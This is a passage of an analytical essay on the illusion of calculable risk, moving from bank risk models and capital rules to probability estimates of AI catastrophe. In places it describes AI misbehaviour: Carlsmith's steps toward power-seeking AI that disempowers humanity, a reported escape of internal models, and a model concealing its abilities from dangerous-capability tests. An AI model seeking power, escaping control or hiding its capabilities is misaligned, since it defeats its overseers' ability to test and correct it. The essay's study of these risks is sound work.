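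The clearest example of the illusion may be "economic capital", a version of VaR that covers all of a bank's risks over a whole year. Deutsche Bank reported economic capital of €13,611 million at the end of 2007, at a confidence level of 99.98%. This means the bank should lose more than that amount only once in 5,000 years, a period far longer than its records cover. Jorion thinks the figure was accurate to within several billion euros at best, and objects to reporting it to five digits. Until 2007, the insurer AIG used the same sort of calculation to claim that it had $15 billion more capital than it needed. It later required a $170 billion government rescue.

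A bank can at least check its one-day VaR forecasts 250 times a year, but nobody could check these annual figures before it was too late.

### Did the bankers believe the numbers?

A bank that uses a bad model because doing so is profitable is not under an illusion. Neth, Meder and colleagues, in *Homo heuristicus in the financial world* (2014), acknowledge that economists still disagree about what caused the crisis, and list deregulation, aggressive selling of risky mortgages, speculative bubbles and bad incentives among the possible causes. Andrew Haldane, then a senior official at the Bank of England, argued in 2009 that big banks had not seriously tested themselves against disaster because they knew governments would rescue them.

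High leverage made banks vulnerable regardless of what anyone believed about risk. At the end of 2006, UBS had capital equal to 1.7% of its assets, so a 1.7% fall in their value would wipe out that capital. The models may have contributed to the leverage, since low measured volatility made heavy borrowing look safe.

Some evidence does suggest that banks put too much trust in the numbers. According to Jorion's summary of their report, supervisors who compared large banks after 2007 found that the worst performers applied their models strictly, relied on credit ratings and did not test their assumptions about correlation. Managers at these banks often ignored warnings from their own risk staff. The banks that did better also used models, but they varied the assumptions and combined the results with judgement. This supports Gigerenzer's complaint about people who think calculation is enough,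 but it gives little reason to abandon calculation.

### Equal shares against optimisation

Gigerenzer's remedy is to use simpler rules, and his favourite financial example is dividing money equally among N assets, known as 1/N. The sophisticated alternative comes from the economist Harry Markowitz, who showed in 1952 how to get the highest expected return for a given variance. His method requires an estimate of each asset's average return and variance, and of the covariance between every pair:

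N + N + N(N − 1)/2 = (N² + 3N)/2

Markowitz's method requires 65 estimates for 10 assets and 5,150 for 100, while the 1/N rule requires none. The finance researchers Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared the two in 2009 and found that Markowitz's method and its modern variants failed to outperform equal division. Their simulations suggested that, with 25 assets, the complex methods would need more than 3,000 months of data, or 250 years, to do better.

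The explanation is that prediction error has two sources besides random noise, bias and variance. Bias is the error that remains on average because a method cannot match the true pattern. Variance here measures how much the method's answers change from one sample of data to another. The expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance plus the noise. A rule like 1/N ignores the data, so it has bias but no variance. A flexible method has less bias but may fit chance patterns in a small sample.

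Aikman and colleagues illustrate this with daily temperatures in London in 2000. They describe fitting curves of varying complexity to samples of 30 noisy observations, then using the curves to predict temperatures for the whole year. A cubic curve predicted best. A quadratic was too simple, but it still predicted better than a curve with ten powers of the date.

All this shows the harm done by scarce data, which is a different problem from outcomes that nobody can list. In DeMiguel's simulations, the optimiser would beat 1/N given enough data, so returns followed a stable pattern it could learn. Neth and colleagues accept that Markowitz's method would do better with plenty of data, but they reply that markets change, so only a small part of any long record is still relevant. That is a good reason to doubt that anyone will ever have 250 years of usable data. But an asset's return is still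 a number, and the comparison involves no unimagined events. The 1/N rule also can't help an investor choose the N assets. Someone who divided money equally among 25 top-rated mortgage tranches in 2006 would have followed the rule and still held only mortgage securities.

A simulation of bank capital by Aikman and colleagues has the same limitation. The international Basel I rules of 1988 required banks to hold £8 of capital for every £100 of company loans, however risky the borrower. Basel II, published in 2004, let banks estimate the probability of default themselves and put it into a formula intended to limit losses greater than capital to once in 1,000 years. The researchers created long artificial histories by resampling company default rates from 1920 to 2011. For a typical portfolio, losses exceeded capital about ten times as often as intended when the bank estimated probabilities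 from the previous five years, and never under Basel I's flat rule.

The flat rule also required about 50% more capital than the formula, which made it safer regardless of its simplicity. But a simple rule based on credit ratings still did better than the formula when the researchers gave it the same average capital. For the riskiest loans, the formula gave better protection, though it required far more capital. The formula also met its target when it had about 20 years of data instead of five. The simulation built its artificial future from pieces of the real past, so it could show the danger of using too few years of data but could not include anything new.

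### Predicting which banks would fail

Aikman and colleagues also studied real failures, using a sample of 116 banks in 25 countries. These were nearly all the world's banks with more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. By the end of 2009, 42 had failed, counting those that survived only through government support.

The researchers compared two measures of capital. The leverage ratio divides capital by total assets, weighting all assets equally, while the risk-weighted ratio gives less weight to supposedly safer assets. For each measure, they chose the cut-off that maximized the gap between the share of failed banks it correctly identified and the share of surviving banks it wrongly flagged. A leverage ratio cut-off of about 4.15% identified 74% of the failures and flagged 35% of the survivors, a gap of 39 percentage points. The gap for the risk-weighted ratio was about 22 points.

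They then built a decision tree, which a supervisor would use by asking up to four questions about a bank:

1. Is its leverage ratio below 4.1%? If so, flag it.
2. Is its stock-market value below 16.8% of its risk-weighted assets? If so, flag it.
3. Does it borrow relatively little from other financial institutions and markets? If so, clear it.
4. Are its loans more than 1.4 times its deposits? If so, flag it; otherwise clear it.

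The tree caught 82% of the failures but also flagged half of the survivors, so the gap between the two rates was smaller than for the leverage ratio alone. It flagged UBS at the first question but cleared Wachovia, an American bank brought down partly by its risky mortgages.

These figures come from the same banks that the researchers used to set the cut-offs. For a fairer test, they built trees and regression models on 70% of the banks and tested them on the other 30%, repeating this 1,000 times. With four indicators, regression beat the computer-built trees but not the tree the researchers had designed by judgement. With three, the computer-built trees tended to do better than regression. Overall, the two methods performed about equally well, although a tree is much easier to explain to a bank's managers.

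The study does not show how the leverage ratio would compare with banks' own risk models, because its risk-weighted ratio came from Basel I, which had only four broad classes of risk. All the tests also involved a single crisis, with indicators chosen by people who knew how it had turned out.

### Haldane's case for simple rules

In a 2012 speech called "The Dog and the Frisbee", Haldane argued that complex problems such as financial regulation need simple rules. A dog can catch a frisbee without solving equations of motion, by running so that the angle at which it sees the frisbee stays constant. Financial regulation had instead grown more complex. According to Aikman and colleagues, the number of calculations behind a large bank's capital requirement rose within a generation from single figures to hundreds of thousands, and perhaps millions.

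Banks can look for ways around a rule. If regulators looked only at leverage, banks could meet the limit while buying the riskiest assets it allowed. Aikman and colleagues found that the leverage ratio predicted failure less well among American banks, which already had to obey a leverage limit. Neth and colleagues suspect that simple rules are harder to evade, because violations are easier to see, but concede that this is speculative. Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021), who also used data from before the crisis, favour a small set of different measures over any single one.

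Regulators have moved some way towards Haldane's position. A policy brief from the European finance forum SUERF (2023) describes the final version of the next accord, Basel III, as a step towards simplicity. But regulators have kept risk weights, with a margin for error. In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus*, the Financial Policy Committee sets a benchmark for the banking system's capital of about 13% of risk-weighted assets. Two of those percentage points are meant to cover gaps and shortcomings in how banks measure risks.

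## Is it an illusion to put a probability on AI catastrophe?

Many people who work on AI give a probability that it will wipe out humanity, though nobody can check that figure against a run of results, as a bank can with its one-day VaR. In September 2026, Fortune (2026) reported on a post by Evan Hubinger, who leads research at the AI company Anthropic on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. He wrote that AI could kill all humans, and put the chance at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade".

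### How far the estimates differ

People in the field call an estimated probability of AI catastrophe a p(doom). *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) lists estimates from below 0.01% (Yann LeCun, an AI researcher) to above 95% (Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of AI development).

Some of the spread arises because people are answering different questions. Hubinger was talking about extinction within ten years. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. The figure for one person can also vary by source. Axios gives 10% to 20% for Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, while Growiec and Prettner list him at about 50%.

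But people also disagree about exactly the same question. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting competitions) spent months trying to change each other's minds. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, report these estimates of the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

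| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

Few participants moved much, although the organisers paid them for persuading others.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey that asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed with nine statements. 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate such risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The answers formed two clusters, one treating AI as a tool that people can control and the other as an agent that they may be unable to control. The least worried experts also knew least about the main ideas in AI safety. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who find the subject implausible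 may not read about it. Only about a tenth of the people Field emailed replied, so the percentages may not hold for the whole profession.

### How Carlsmith reached 5%

Most of these figures come without any working. An exception is the estimate by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He divided one route to disaster by 2070 into six steps, and gave each a degree of belief on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

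1. People can build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks such as research or strategy, make plans, and understand what power would gain them (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of the systems in use do seek power, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
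5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential (95%).

The product is the probability that all six happen:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%.

The result is very sensitive to small changes in the steps. Adding ten percentage points to each, with the last capped at 100%, raises it to 12.7%, and subtracting ten lowers it to 1.6%, an almost eightfold difference. Yet it would be hard to find evidence that the third step should be 40% rather than 30% or 50%. By May 2022 Carlsmith's own estimate had risen above 10%. His note on the change gives no new figures for the steps, but adding about seven points to each would have been enough.

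Carlsmith called his 5% estimate "highly-unstable" and named several ways it could mislead. People are reluctant to give any step a very high probability, so a longer list of steps tends to produce a lower estimate. Catastrophe could also happen without one of the steps, which would make 5% too low. But the estimate could also be too high, because most of the people he discussed the subject with already worried about it, and he suspected that visions of the future as specific as this one are usually wrong. He gave numbers anyway because he thought readers would learn even less about what he believed from a phrase like "significant risk".

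The way someone divides up the question can determine the answer completely. Growiec and Prettner use four steps: transformative AI arrives (p₁), it takes over key decisions (p₂), its goals conflict with human welfare (p₃), or its goals start out compatible but it cannot correct them when they go wrong (p₄). Their formula is:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Someone who knows nothing about the formula's inputs might set each one to 50%. The formula then gives 0.125 + 0.0625, or about 19%. With Carlsmith's six steps, the same person would get 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%, and if asked directly whether AI will cause a catastrophe, they might say 50%. None of these answers contains any information about AI, so anyone who treated the 19% as a finding would be under the calculable-risk illusion.

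### The case against using the numbers

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI. In their view, a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept. A probability can provide one if it comes from similar past cases, a reliable model of how the event would happen, or a forecaster with a proven record on that kind of question. They think none of these is available for human extinction from AI.

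Insurers can estimate a driver's accident risk from the records of similar drivers, and the estimate might vary by about 20% depending on which drivers they choose. For AI, people have tried comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. They accept that the difference from car insurance is one of degree, since no event has a perfect set of comparisons.

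Like an AI catastrophe, an asteroid impact large enough to end civilisation has no precedent in human history, but scientists can estimate its probability. They extrapolate from thousands of observed small impacts to large ones, and they use data from nuclear tests to work out how big an impact would have to be to do that much damage. Nobody has a comparable theory relating today's AI to future disasters, which would depend on politics and on inventions that don't exist yet.

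That leaves judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as guesswork that looks like measurement. Experts express vague fears as precise numbers, which policymakers then interpret as vaguely as before. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the probability of AI catastrophe at only 15%.

*Dark Speculation*, by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), adds that nobody can list all the harms AI might do, whereas the standard mathematics of probability applies to a set of events that people can at least describe. Doctors, for example, know what liver damage looks like even before they know how often a new drug causes it. Advanced AI may cause some harms that nobody has imagined.

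This is a serious problem for an estimate that adds up separate routes to disaster, because it will leave some out. It is less of a problem for a direct estimate of extinction by 2100, since humanity will either be extinct by then or not, whatever the cause. Unimagined events can also lower the risk, because they include safeguards as well as dangers.

### Judging without frequencies

The sceptics are right that AI catastrophe has no frequency, but a probability can also express a degree of belief, which doesn't need one. The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, gives the example of the space shuttle. NASA's managers said they aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches. Neither group had large statistical trials to go on. Two of the shuttles' 135 missions ended in disaster, so the engineers' estimate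 was far closer to the actual rate than the managers' target. But the engineers knew the shuttle in detail, and nobody knows a future AI system that well.

Forecasters can also build a track record on events that happen only once, such as a particular election or war. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the event happens, a forecaster who gave it 80% scores 0.04, and one who gave it 30% scores 0.49. A low average over hundreds of different events shows skill.

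Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for geopolitics but deny that the skill carries over to AI catastrophe, since nobody would believe a good election forecaster who announced, without evidence, that aliens were about to land. They also argue that you can't tell from scores whether someone exaggerates very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know every true probability, but one never forecasts below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take about a trillion forecasts for Brier scores to show reliably which forecaster is better.

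That result depends on long shots being rare among the questions. Someone who suspected exaggeration could ask only about long shots. Suppose the cautious forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events whose true probability is one in a million. If those forecasts were right, about three of the events should happen, and the chance of none happening would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So a few hundred questions could reveal the exaggeration, but only for risks whose outcomes become known within a reasonable time.

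The tournament's organisers could not wait until 2100 to score the forecasts, so they rewarded people partly for predicting one another's forecasts. This works if thinking harder brings everyone closer to the truth. Narayanan and Kapoor object that when there is little evidence, people may copy the published medians instead. The two prefer forecasts of AI milestones, such as test results or effects on jobs, which can soon be checked. These forecasts could test Carlsmith's first step but would reveal little about his fifth.

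### Ranges and unavoidable choices

Giving a range instead of a single figure avoids some false precision. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, calculates a best estimate of about 1.6% for catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but argues that averages mislead when the inputs could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. The essay instead presents a distribution in which the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%.

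Still, a person deciding what to do can't ignore the average. If you think the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 20%, your overall probability of catastrophe is about 10%, even though you don't believe 10% is the correct figure. The ends of the range are also guesses, but stating them shows that research to find out which is correct could be very valuable, which a lone "10%" hides. Axios notes that inside an AI company such a figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while outsiders hear it as they would hear a one-in-ten chance of a plane crash.

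Price's main argument is that people have to make a decision even if they lack good numbers, because doing nothing is one of the options. His rule is that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less probable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

Under the rule, a precaution that costs C and removes a share r of the probability p of a loss L is worth taking if p × r × L is greater than C, so p must be above C/(rL). If the loss is 1,000 times the cost and the precaution removes a tenth of the risk, the threshold is 1%. The AI experts' median of 3% would justify it, but the superforecasters' 0.38% would not. If the precaution removed half of the risk, the threshold would be 0.2%, and both estimates would justify it. So a wide range of estimates is sometimes enough to make a decision. Growiec and Prettner also work backwards from the decision. They ask how high a risk a planner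 acting for humanity should accept in return for faster economic growth, rather than predicting p(doom).

Price's rule leaves out r, which can be as uncertain as p and could even be negative. Narayanan and Kapoor believe it is negative for restrictions on AI development, which they expect to increase the danger. Aryeh Englander, a reader of their essay, replied that if the future is too uncertain for the forecasters to predict, it is also too uncertain for Narayanan and Kapoor to predict the effect of restrictions.

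The underlying disagreement is about who has to prove their case. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden on anyone who wants to restrict what others may do, as a court puts it on the prosecution. Price puts it on anyone who wants to dismiss the danger, and compares this to an emergency room, where doctors accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack. Which comparison is right depends on how people weigh lost freedom and lost benefits against a possible catastrophe, so better probabilities would not settle the question.

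### Why quiet years reassure so little

A low estimate can be an illusion just as a high one can. We cannot tell from years without a catastrophe, any more than the turkey could from its feedings, whether AI will always be safe or only until it is able to overpower people. Carpenter and colleagues warn of what Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that the worst thing that has happened is the worst that can happen.

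AI differs from the farmyard in that smaller things can go wrong first. In August 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* carried the headline "Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic". An incident like that is more likely if AI systems are hard to control than if they are obedient tools, so, unlike a feeding, it is evidence about which they are. People can also reduce the danger by responding to it. Carlsmith expected such warnings to come first, which is partly why he left a 35% chance that his fourth step would not happen.

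### What Gigerenzer thinks about AI

Gigerenzer (2023) argues in *Psychological AI* that complex algorithms do best in stable, well-defined situations with plenty of data, such as chess. He calls this the stable-world principle. His main example is Google Flu Trends, which used internet searches to estimate how many people were seeing a doctor about flu. It had learned that flu comes in winter, and it failed when swine flu broke out in the spring of 2009. From 2007 to 2015 its average error was 20%, compared with 9% for a rule that repeated the latest week's figure.

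This claim about prediction doesn't settle whether AI could be dangerous. A system could be poor at forecasting flu and still be good at breaking into computers. Axios describes great advances in AI's autonomy and hacking ability in the year to September 2026.

Gigerenzer doesn't seem very worried about an AI takeover. He writes of "the fiction of a superintelligence" and rejects both panic and hype in an extract from his book *How to Stay Smart in a Smart World* (Gigerenzer, 2025, in *From the Page*). His main concern, according to the notes to his El Podcast interview, *Why AI Still Loses to Humans*, is people becoming less capable and losing their autonomy.

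Gigerenzer does not appear to have applied the turkey illusion to estimates of AI catastrophe. None of these works does so, and none of his titles in the Harding Center's *Scientific Publications*, a list that goes back to 2019, refers to the subject. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such estimates are falsely precise, and Carpenter and colleagues make the argument about unlisted harms. Gigerenzer's general position would imply a stronger conclusion than either argument. If even subjective probabilities are meaningless when some outcomes are unknown, then 0.38% is as meaningless as 10%. His position would also make it hard to justify calling superintelligence a fiction, because that is a confident prediction about a technology that keeps changing in unexpected ways.

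### What the sceptics would use instead

Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They rule out restrictions on AI development. Englander accepts the general idea but adds that the policies should also do good if the risk is high, which is a much harder test.

Precautionary rules are another possibility. The usual argument for them is that nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe (Grey and Segerie, 2025, *The AI Risk Spectrum*). Carpenter and colleagues discuss one such rule, the "if-then" commitment proposed by Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk. A developer promises to shut a model down if it shows a particular dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Like the decision tree for banks, this needs a test and a cut-off but no probability of disaster. But testers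 look only for abilities they have thought of, and a model might conceal what it can do.

Carpenter and colleagues' proposal is meant to lengthen the list. It is modelled on a US government programme in which insurers estimate their losses from imaginary terrorist attacks. One scenario is a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta, with the wind direction specified. For AI, one team would write detailed stories of possible disasters, and a separate group of underwriters would estimate how likely and how costly each one is. The teams would then publish the results and start again with a new story. The groups are kept independent so that the writers don't judge their own stories, because adding details can make a story more convincing even though it can only make the story less probable.

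The process should gradually identify harms that no one had imagined, but it would still involve probabilities. Underwriters have no claims data for a disaster that has never happened, so their estimates would be degrees of belief.
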